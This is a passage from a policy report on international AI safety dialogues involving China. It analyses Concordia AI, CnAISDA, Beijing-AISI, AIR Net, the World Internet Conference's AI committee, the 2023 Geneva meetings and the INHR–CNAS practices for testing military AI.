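The hosts also had personal connections. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia, is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose profile *Kwan Yee Ng* lists Track II AI dialogues among the projects she manages. These connections make a workshop easier to arrange, but they may also lead the hosts to invite people they already know. Guest and colleagues hoped to avoid this by adding new participants.

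### Reporting Chinese debates to foreigners

Most foreigners who follow AI safety in China can't read the original documents. Concordia publishes a newsletter and longer reports on the state of AI safety in China. The newsletter had reached its 31st issue by 29 October 2026, and the most recent report came out in July 2026. The newsletter often separates the facts of a development from the writers' view of its implications, so readers can accept one without the other.

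Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260, a national standards committee, had set up a working group on AI safety. It concluded that the subject was becoming a higher priority for the committee, which might lead to faster standards. A new working group is weak evidence of a change in priorities, but the issue also told readers to watch for an updated standards plan, which gave them a way to check the conclusion later.

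After its first report came out in 2023, Concordia also directly briefed more than a dozen foreign organisations, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Tse also gave copies of the first report to other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. In the 2024 edition, Concordia counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two focused on frontier AI safety. Thorbecke's count of about a dozen starts in 2023, so comparing the two figures does not show how fast the field has grown.

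Concordia's published research helps foreign organisers decide whom to invite, though how often it also advises them on this is not public. For the 2024 report, its researchers collected papers on frontier model safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They looked at the last two or three names on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers, and selected any group in which one such person had worked on at least three papers. This produced 11 groups, mostly at universities, which a foreign organiser could use as a first list of technical guests.

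The method measures research output, not influence in government. To judge that influence, an organiser would need the kind of detail Concordia gave in its account of the 2025 conference, which drew attention to Zheng Nanning, a former university president. Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the risks of frontier AI, but he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of 24 senior officials, in April. A foreigner who saw only the conference programme could easily have missed why his warning about self-improving AI mattered.

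Relying on a single source to explain China is risky for a foreign organiser. The host of The Cognitive Revolution had never been to China and claimed no expertise on it, yet Tse's account led him to doubt that China was racing recklessly towards advanced AI. Tse may be right, but an organiser could end up depending on Concordia AI, a small organisation, for its understanding of Chinese opinion, its guest list and its co-host. An independent opinion on even a few of the suggested guests would help.

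### Summits and international reports

Concordia also represents Chinese civil society at meetings that governments convene. Tse attended the 2023 summit in Britain, and Concordia was one of ten academic and civil-society organisations invited to the Seoul summit. Ng helped write the interim scientific report that ministers discussed there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her among its contributors.

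In Seoul, Tse asked for the scientific report's section on dangerous uses of AI in science to cover chemistry as well as biology. He also told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for risks such as cyberattacks. Foreign governments might have heard the same facts from an official as a defence of Chinese policy, but Tse presented them alongside a request for stricter international limits.

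These invitations help Concordia at home, because Chinese institutions work with it partly for its access to foreign governments. But they depend on the next summit's host government keeping a place for civil society, whereas a state body such as CAICT would probably join China's official delegation if Beijing wanted it there.

### What a non-state partner can arrange

Concordia has worked with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tianjin University, among others. Because it doesn't belong to any of them, it can probably bring rival institutions together more easily than one of the rivals could.

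Concordia AI has little formal authority. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to possible Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes, lists the five most promising in a table: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and BAAI. Concordia is not in the table, probably because it cannot represent a ministry, adopt a national standard or commit a large laboratory to a testing programme. It can help draft a standard through the relevant committee, but the committee decides whether to adopt it.

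Whether Concordia can act as a Chinese partner unit depends on how it is registered, since a company would not qualify. The word "startup" and the name "Concordia Consulting" both suggest a company, though neither is strong evidence. If Concordia is registered as a social organisation, it might qualify. A foreign organiser should ask to see the registration before planning a mainland meeting that relies on Concordia as the partner unit.

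The 2025 workshop suggests a way around the problem. If Carnegie needed a partner unit, Tsinghua could have filled that role while Concordia helped with the subject matter and the guests. Whether the hosts divided the work this way is unknown. The drawback for the foreign side is that Tsinghua would have its own say over the agenda, and its reporting rules might apply.

Concordia would also be more exposed than its partners if the authorities became suspicious of foreign contacts. CISS could turn to Tsinghua and the ministries that commission its research, and BAAI would still have its laboratory. Concordia's partners might defend it, but they could also drop it without losing much. Tse says that Concordia also convenes forums in Singapore, so it could continue some of its work there, though probably with fewer Chinese officials attending.

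### Whether Concordia gives too favourable a picture

Concordia's reporting is also meant to counter the claim that China is indifferent to AI risks. Ng told the Carnegie Council podcast that influential people had described AI as a zero-sum competition and claimed that China was unlikely to act on the risks. In the *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse argued that China's supposed indifference was a flawed reason for the United States to neglect safety. Making this argument gives Concordia some incentive to emphasise evidence of Chinese concern.

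Criticism of Concordia by name is hard to find, either for being too favourable to Beijing or too close to Western funders. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, makes a broader criticism relevant to Concordia's work. It supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's aims for AI severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies, citing standards from China's internet regulator as an example.

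The choice of topics in Concordia's 2024 report partly supports this criticism. The report concentrates on frontier risks and leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and most questions of AI security. It explains these limits, which are reasonable for a report on AI safety. But a foreigner who read nothing else would learn most about the part of Chinese policy that looks most like Western AI safety, and less about political control of model outputs.

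Concordia does point out weaknesses in Chinese institutions' work. It noted in the same report that several influential industry associations were working mainly on content and data security, not frontier safety. A year later, it wrote in its newsletter that Chinese companies' accounts of how they were carrying out their safety commitments were "relatively generic", and that an updated commitment no longer mentioned particular technologies such as AI agents. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk at a FAR.AI event, Ng said that a new TC260 framework discussed frontier risks extensively, but that it was unclear how much these would affect the final standards.

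Concordia also tests models, including DeepSeek's, and reports unwelcome results. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold. These findings are technical, so they are weak evidence of how freely Concordia could criticise a ministry or describe officials' use of AI to control speech. On those subjects, a foreign organiser needs sources that do not depend on the Chinese government's goodwill.

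## The China AI Safety and Development Association and Beijing-AISI

Concordia AI can advise foreign organisers but has no authority to represent China. CnAISDA claims to represent China, and it gives foreign AI safety institutes a counterpart with a website, a postal address and well-known leaders. Beijing-AISI works for a single city, but its dean, Yi Zeng, co-leads two international projects with a Cambridge researcher.

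### How China got a counterpart institute

The most detailed account of CnAISDA is the Carnegie Endowment's June 2025 study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They found no sign of a plan for a Chinese institute until BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments by the US-based scientist Max Tegmark.

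Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. In September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. So the name, and probably the idea of a network, existed about five months before the launch.

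Eight institutions founded CnAISDA:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two research bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Because the institute is a network, the government did not have to choose a single member as the national institute. CCID is the least obvious member, because it had played little part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, so it may provide administrative support. Singer and colleagues also suggest it may represent industrial development among members that focus mostly on safety. Some of CCID's work serves the military industry, which matters to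 foreign organisers considering sharing technical material with the network.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Other governments had already formed an international network of AI safety institutes without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published four days before the summit, presents CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in that network.

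Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, introduced CnAISDA in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Xue is well placed to put foreign experts in touch with Chinese officials. He advises the State Council, and he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. He is also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a Tsinghua master's programme that recruits about 80 per cent of its students from outside China.

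### What CnAISDA does

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes test advanced models, but CnAISDA did not appear to be structured to do so. Its website was only in English. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

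CnAISDA members including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have run safety evaluations of models. Some tested for content that the Chinese government considers harmful, and others for dangers such as advice on making toxic chemicals. A foreign institute that wants to compare test methods will therefore need to work with a member, whether or not CnAISDA introduces them.

The document that CnAISDA shared at its launch proposed that the UN play a central role in AI governance and that safety institutes discuss common risks and exchange good practice. It also covered misuse by terrorists, scientific agreement on red lines, and help for developing countries. China has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the UN, so Singer and colleagues saw the role for safety institutes as a sign that Beijing was willing to engage outside the UN as well.

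The English and Chinese texts of this document differ on warning thresholds, an important point for AI safety. In English, the founders propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they propose to give early warning of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which someone has to act. Under the Chinese wording, a government could still decide case by case when to issue a warning. The difference may come from translation, but a foreign institute that wants to discuss thresholds with CnAISDA should not assume that all the association's members have agreed to them.

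CnAISDA's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home.

### Its relation to the government

When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying of CISS wrote that it had government support. Concordia noted in a newsletter that no government representative had yet endorsed it publicly. Singer and colleagues found Fu's claim credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government. They thought the department supporting it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

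Later that year, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reported that an official from the planning commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. By July 2026, CnAISDA's members were using stronger language. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an announcement from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in its exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

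One official backs CnAISDA, but it is unclear who can give it instructions. The planning commission may supervise it closely, or may only have approved its creation. The ministries that regulate AI, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, could also have some influence. Until this is clearer, a foreign institute cannot tell whether a CnAISDA proposal has a ministry's approval or comes only from a few professors.

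This ambiguity is useful to both sides, because foreign officials can meet CnAISDA without opening official talks and Beijing can disown anything its members say. But it is hard to join a Track II dialogue as a private individual while representing a country. An organiser who invites someone from CnAISDA should ask in what capacity they will attend.

### Its work since the launch

CnAISDA's first large public appearance in China was at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It held panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents. CAICT's voluntary safety commitments for companies also reappeared under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign this one. The three researchers judged in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had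 so far taken little substantive action, and they still found no dedicated staff or budget.

On 18 July 2026, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA organised a closed evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Science and technology officials from foreign embassies in China also attended. I-AIIG did not specify in its announcement in what capacity they attended, so the event could have been a Track 1.5 dialogue or closer to a diplomatic briefing.

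Andrew Yao opened the evening by listing three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play.

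The speakers covered more technical subjects than a body that only represents China abroad would need. I-AIIG also announced that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research" on safety evaluation. But the work the speakers presented seems to have come from members such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The evening shows that CnAISDA can bring its members' research to a foreign audience, but doesn't establish that it now has its own researchers.

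### Does a single network widen or narrow foreign access?

CnAISDA could make China easier to approach, because a foreign institute no longer has to work out which of a dozen organisations to contact. Singer and colleagues thought a clear point of contact could be useful even if CnAISDA added no new capacity. The best evidence that some people use it this way is that foreign delegates and embassy officials attended the July 2026 dialogue, but many of them were already in Shanghai for the conference and might have met the same experts anyway.

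Specialists had also identified most of the likely counterparts before the launch. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, October 2024) recommended five bodies, and all except TC260 are members of CnAISDA or part of a member. CnAISDA therefore probably helps newcomers more than it helps organisers who already know the field.

Established foreign organisers still seem to work directly with individual Chinese institutions. Five months after CnAISDA's launch, the Safe AI Forum's two partners in Shanghai were both CnAISDA co-founders, but they acted under their own names. Brookings has continued to work with CISS. Before CnAISDA existed, the British institute approached Chinese organisations directly, and Singapore tested models with BAAI. None of these cases suggests that foreigners need CnAISDA's permission to meet its members.

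A network can also influence which Chinese views foreigners hear. At the July 2026 event, all four named speakers came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the prepared talks represented only two of the eight founding members, although other guests could speak in the discussion. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units, and the fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, is not a founding member. The organisers did not publish a guest list, so it is impossible to tell whether they left anyone out on purpose.

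Several important institutions are not among CnAISDA's founders, including Fudan University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Concordia AI, Beijing-AISI and every Chinese AI company. Some of them still have good access to foreigners. For example, people from Fudan and Concordia joined IDAIS in Shanghai after CnAISDA's launch. If CnAISDA's members wanted to control foreign contacts, they have not had much success so far.

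The lack of companies matters more for a foreign institute that wants to know how Chinese developers test their models. Tsinghua can explain policy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can explain its own evaluations, but neither can speak for DeepSeek or Alibaba. An institute with time for only one meeting could easily learn a lot about what Chinese academics think but little about what the companies do.

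American organisers face a further difficulty because in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign organisations and technology transfers to them. The three researchers point out in AI Frontiers that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI. An American group could deal with Tsinghua and avoid BAAI, but it would have less control over a technical document after sharing it with the whole network.

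### Yi Zeng and Beijing-AISI

Zeng is linked to CnAISDA through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research academy. He was a professor at its Institute of Automation, one of CnAISDA's eight founders, and CnAISDA's website listed him among its leaders. He researches brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. He has also served on the UN's advisory body on AI and on a national committee that helps shape Chinese AI policy. In 2023, he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

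In November 2025, China Daily (2025) listed three further posts for Zeng: director of a research centre on AI ethics at the Institute of Automation, dean of Beijing-AISI, and co-chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee. A foreign partner could thus reach an academy laboratory, a city institute and an international organisation through him. But all three contacts could weaken together if he changed jobs or fell out of favour.

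His posts may have changed. Guangming Online's *乌镇声音｜曾毅* (2026), an interview published on 5 November, describes him as a chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee and a chair professor at Renmin University, but does not mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences or Beijing-AISI. He was still the institute's dean in March, and the interviewer may have left out some of his titles.

Beijing-AISI describes itself as a "new-type research and development institution" that connects safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality, and it appears to test Chinese models. It also aims to take part in national strategy and "amplify China's voice" abroad, so it will probably defend Chinese policy as well as discuss risk with foreign partners.

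Zeng does both in his own writing. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, he praised China's "whole-of-nation approach" and welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and 29 countries had agreed that month to establish. He argued that most existing intergovernmental AI bodies neglected poorer countries. In the November interview, he proposed that governments warn AI companies about safety hazards as a public service and tell each other about serious incidents. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September could serve a similar purpose.

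### AIR Net

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge. In November 2025 he and Zeng launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which they co-chair. AIR Net operates under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which focuses on countries in China's Belt and Road programme. It plans regular meetings on selected topics, joint research and scientific reports.

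AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 39 members, including the co-chairs and advisers. Of these, 25 work at institutions in mainland China, two in Hong Kong and 12 elsewhere. The foreign members come from countries such as Germany, Brazil, Russia and New Zealand, but none is from an American university or a Western AI company. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, the network offers contact with Chinese researchers in law, psychology and philosophy as well as computer science, but it would be a poor substitute for a US-China dialogue.

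AIR Net also includes people from outside CnAISDA's founding group. One expert member works for Concordia AI, listed under its Chinese name, Anyuan AI, and one adviser comes from Fudan. But the two networks share several prominent people. Xue Lan is also an AIR Net adviser, and Xu Wei and CAICT's Wei Kai are expert members. A foreigner who joined both networks would meet some new researchers but often talk to the same senior figures.

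The co-chairs' joint statement is much more general than the IDAIS statements. In it, they ask researchers to think long term, warn about ethical risks, advise on policy and listen to the public, but they propose no red lines or safety tests. Almost any researcher could sign it, which helps a new network attract members from many countries. It is also therefore weak evidence of what Chinese and foreign members would agree on when discussing harder questions.

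### A foreign co-lead at the World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is an international organisation based in Beijing, best known for its annual summit in Wuzhen. Six bodies initiated it in 2022: GSMA, the global association of mobile operators, and five Chinese bodies. The Chinese bodies were Alibaba, Tencent, Zhijiang Lab, the body that manages China's internet addresses, and the one that responds to its network emergencies.

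WIC set up a permanent AI committee in 2024. Its chief chair in November 2025 was Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud (China Daily, 2025). The committee runs programmes on standards, industry, and safety and governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic, co-lead the safety programme. The standards programme also has a foreign co-lead, John Higgins (China Daily, 2025).

At Wuzhen on 8 November 2025, the safety programme released its first main report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Besides the two co-leads and the writing group, the report lists 61 experts and contributors from 44 institutions. The table counts them by the location of their institution, not by nationality, and leaves out two WIC staff members.

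| Type of institution | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Companies | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Research institutes, public bodies and associations | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 44 | 4 | 11 |

Of the 11 contributors from elsewhere, three work at German universities and two at Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Britain, Brazil and Russia each have one academic on the list. The others come from the Cloud Security Alliance (an American industry group), the Arab ICT Organization, and a firm called IQuilibriumAI. As with AIR Net, American universities and leading Western AI companies are missing.

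Mainland companies are much better represented than in the other dialogues. Their 22 contributors come from telecoms operators, equipment makers, cybersecurity firms, the online arms of state media, and AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The programme gives its foreign co-lead access to parts of Chinese industry that the scientists' meetings rarely include, though many of these companies use AI more than they build advanced models.

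Six of CnAISDA's eight founders also contributed, so a Chinese institution can belong to one network and still work through another. For a foreign safety institute, CnAISDA is the more obvious choice, while WIC suits foreign organisers who want to meet a wide range of companies and do not mind a more official setting.

The list of contributors shows little about influence, because a contributor could have supplied text or only made comments. The writing group is better evidence. Five of its 14 members are from Zeng's institutes, seven from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from WIC. None works for a foreign institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not a member, though he may have shaped the report through meetings or comments on drafts.

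In the report, Zeng and colleagues want a global framework centred on the UN and guided by the idea of a "community with a shared future for humankind", a phrase from Chinese diplomacy. They criticise export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking, and cite two American think tanks, RAND and Brookings, to argue that such controls can hurt the countries that impose them. They present China's own rules on generative AI as examples of good practice, but also describe American work on risk management and joint testing of models without criticism.

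Unlike the foreign scientists in IDAIS, Ó hÉigeartaigh is named at the front of a document that argues against export controls. He may agree with the criticism, as some Western researchers do, or he may have accepted it in order to work with so many Chinese institutions. Either way, readers could reasonably take his name as support for the whole text. A foreign co-lead who wants to avoid this could ask for a separate note of disagreement or a statement of who wrote which chapter.

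### The report promised for 2026

Work on the next report publicly began on 20 March 2026, at a symposium in Beijing that Beijing-AISI co-organised. More than 50 experts, including people from the OECD, UNESCO and Smart Africa, took part in person or online, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Zeng chaired the meeting and presented the year's work plan and the draft outline. Xue Lan, an adviser to the committee, gave one of the main speeches. Ó hÉigeartaigh and a WIC representative gave concluding remarks.

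Ó hÉigeartaigh had a visible role, but Zeng's part set the agenda. The two may have written the plan together beforehand. A WIC representative said "the drafting team" would revise the outline after the meeting but did not name its members. The report was to compare how countries understand the risks of frontier AI and examine whether existing rules could address them. WIC planned to release it at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit as the first of an annual series.

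The committee held another symposium on frontier AI risks in Beijing on 15 July, and Amandeep Singh Gill of the UN sent a video address. The source is a machine-written summary on the financial news site 金融界, *"前沿AI安全风险协同治理"研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026), so these details need some caution. The summary does not mention the promised report.

The Wuzhen Summit ended on 5 November with about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Zhejiang Daily's *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* (2026) reports that two annual surveys, one of the Chinese internet and one of the world internet, came out there on 4 November. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies leads the writing of both. It is unconfirmed whether the frontier AI report also appeared, or who wrote it. If WIC has released it, the first thing to check is whether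 anyone from outside China has joined the writing group.

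## Dialogues convened by outside organisations with no announced Chinese co-host

Chinese experts have also attended AI dialogues whose foreign organisers announced no Chinese co-host. A private mediation organisation convened two such meetings in Geneva in 2023. INHR, which has offices in the United States and Geneva, runs a longer series on military AI. If no Chinese partner was privately involved in bringing the Chinese participants to these dialogues, a Chinese co-convener may be useful but isn't essential. However, one of the INHR series' funders mentions a Chinese co-organiser, which makes the series weaker evidence for this.

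### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The Shaikh Group, which mostly mediates in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the Geneva meetings in July and October 2023. The Financial Times first made them public in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises its report. Scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research.

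Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* adds that the participants discussed policy proposals related to the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, and the British summit that November. The second Geneva meeting took place before the summit, so the participants can only have discussed plans for it.

Salman Shaikh, the group's founder, told the Financial Times that he wanted to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of AI models used worldwide. According to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), one negotiator expected further meetings on technical proposals for making AI systems respect each society's laws and cultural standards. It is unclear whether those meetings took place.

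ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the Geneva meeting, Asia Business Daily reports, so OpenAI and Anthropic could compare ideas with Chinese academics but not with these competitors. A Chinese co-convener with industry contacts might have brought some of the companies, though they might also have refused any invitation to a secret meeting with American rivals. At the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, five months after the Geneva meeting, the signatories included Chinese developers but no leading Western ones.

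An unnamed negotiator said that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. Asked about the talks by the Financial Times, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. The Chinese government therefore apparently knew that people from state institutions were attending and allowed it. This may have replaced part of what a co-convener normally provides, since a Tsinghua professor who knows that officials do not object needs less reassurance from a Chinese host.

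Neither Il Sole 24 Ore nor Asia Business Daily names the Chinese participants or explains who chose them. The Shaikh Group may have approached them individually, or it may have asked Tsinghua to bring a team, in which case Tsinghua would in effect have been a co-convener.

### INHR's dialogue on military AI

INHR's dialogue began in 2018, according to INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for an event at the UN. INHR co-hosts the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR calls it "trilateral" because it has an American group, a Chinese group and an international one. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 13 participating countries, including India, Russia, South Korea and several in Europe. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs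 donate money, has funded the work.

The dialogue's main product on military AI is CNAS's white paper *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (December 2024), on how armed forces should test AI systems before and after deploying them. It describes nearly two years of discussion and revision among American, Indian, European and Chinese experts. The organisers wanted to find out whether the delegations could agree on how to test weapons that rely heavily on AI.

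In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, two American participants described how the talks had developed. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. When he joined, around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They talked past each other until both sides wrote their definitions down. The Brookings and CISS teams had the same difficulty and also turned to written definitions.

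The other participant, a former senior official who spoke anonymously, said that the Chinese side preferred to start with broad principles and that the Americans used scenarios to show that principles weren't enough. In one scenario, involving the imaginary countries Blue-Land and Green-Land, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. The participants saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency, which led them to the subject of testing.

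### The Thailand meeting

The interviews took place before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official Geneva talks. DefenseScoop does not name the organiser, but two other sources connect the meeting to INHR. INHR says its dialogue with CNAS convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand that month. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* identifies DefenseScoop's anonymous interviewee as a participant in dialogues on AI and biological risks that Founders Pledge funded.

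The Americans hoped to finalise the testing standards in Thailand and planned to start discussing chemical and biological weapons. The white paper appeared seven months later. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and intended to report back afterwards. The anonymous participant assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for the Chinese government, and didn't mind, because Chinese intelligence would carry the message faster.

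The same person recalled a "Chinese official" who had proposed, perhaps as a joke, a 75 per cent safety level for weapons. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant "one dead American". If he was a serving official, the session was closer to Track 1.5 than Track II, but the person recalling him may equally have used "official" loosely for a retired officer or a state employee.

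### The 22 practices

The unsigned text *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) gives fuller versions of the 22 practices that CNAS summarises. The practices fall into three groups.

| Group | Number | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 10 | Plan tests from the start; use realistic conditions; check that operators can supervise the system and that it can comply with the law |
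| Deployment | 5 | Test the whole system as well as its parts; repeat tests before using it somewhere new; prepare for catastrophic errors; monitor systems that keep learning |
| Standards, incidents and confidence-building | 7 | Investigate serious incidents; publish some testing methods; share lessons; consider binding rules; act cautiously until states have more experience |

Under the practice on catastrophic errors, planners should identify, before deployment, the worst mistakes a system could make and how to prevent, detect and correct them. The practice applies above all to "strategic command and control systems", though it does not rule out using AI in them. If an AI system that watches for missile attacks could mistake a satellite launch for one, for example, its developers would have to list this error, decide how operators would notice it, and have a red team try to trigger it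 and find errors they had missed.

The practice on incidents deals with the problem in the pilot scenario. It asks governments to consider standards for four things:

- which incidents are serious enough to investigate, and whether anyone from outside the country should take part
- how investigators get access to classified information and protect it
- how the owner of the system fixes the fault
- how much it tells others

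If Blue-Land's drone killed Green-Land's pilot, Blue-Land would already have committed to investigating and disclosing some information. The former official also wanted countries to stop using such a weapon until they had fixed the fault, but doubted that either China or the United States would let the other lead an investigation. Green-Land would probably still have to trust Blue-Land's findings, so the standards would make an accident easier to explain but could not prove that it was an accident.

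These practices cover testing in more detail than the Chinese proposals in the CISS report of June 2026. Under one of them, states would publish their criteria for how rigorous tests should be, though only "where possible given national security considerations". The former official credited American persuasion for this detail, which is one side's account of its own success. CNAS's summary does not name the experts, so outsiders cannot tell how senior the Chinese members were or whether any had reservations.

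### Who chose the Chinese delegation

Neither CNAS's summary nor the text of the practices names a Chinese institution that chose the delegation or helped organise the work. CNAS's word "delegations" suggests that someone on the Chinese side assembled a team, but INHR could have invited the experts individually and grouped them by country afterwards.

At least one Chinese participant has appeared in public. Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at the National Defense University, was due to speak at INHR's event at the UN in Geneva in September 2025. INHR chose only people who had taken part in the dialogue for that event. Two retired officers from the same university had worked on CISS's glossary of military AI terms, so INHR has reached at least one person with the kind of military background that made CISS a useful partner for Brookings.

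The best evidence of a Chinese co-organiser is in Founders Pledge's list of grants, which includes €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks that "INHR and CACDA" organised as part of a US-China AI dialogue. CACDA is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In April 2024, a month before the Thailand meeting, it also convened an online dialogue on biosecurity with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI announced that dialogue at the time, so CACDA was evidently willing to let a foreign partner name it in public.

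INHR thanks CNAS as its co-host in the 2025 recommendations but does not mention CACDA. CACDA may have helped with only that one session, or INHR may have regarded it as a source of participants and not as a host. The grant was for biological risks, so it does not prove that CACDA was involved in the white paper on weapons. But an arms control association would be a natural place to look for weapons experts, and the Americans planned to discuss both subjects in Thailand. CACDA more likely than not helped bring some of the Chinese participants there, though INHR has not confirmed this.

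In its later work on biology, INHR has named its Chinese partners. The working group met in 2025 in Geneva, online and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a foreign organiser might have needed a Chinese partner unit. In December, INHR presented 20 recommendations to governments at the UN in Geneva. Tianjin University's biosecurity centre co-sponsored the launch, and INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) lists Zhang Weiwen, a scientist at the centre, as a speaker.

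Four of the 14 organisations that endorsed the recommendations work in China: the Tianjin centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. INHR consulted all of them, and the text recommends Tianjin's biosecurity guidelines for scientists as a model. The four also accepted two ideas that might have met resistance in China: "responsible scaling programs", which are an American idea, and the proposal that governments should consider restricting open access to some models with dangerous biological capabilities.

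### Why Chinese experts might attend anyway

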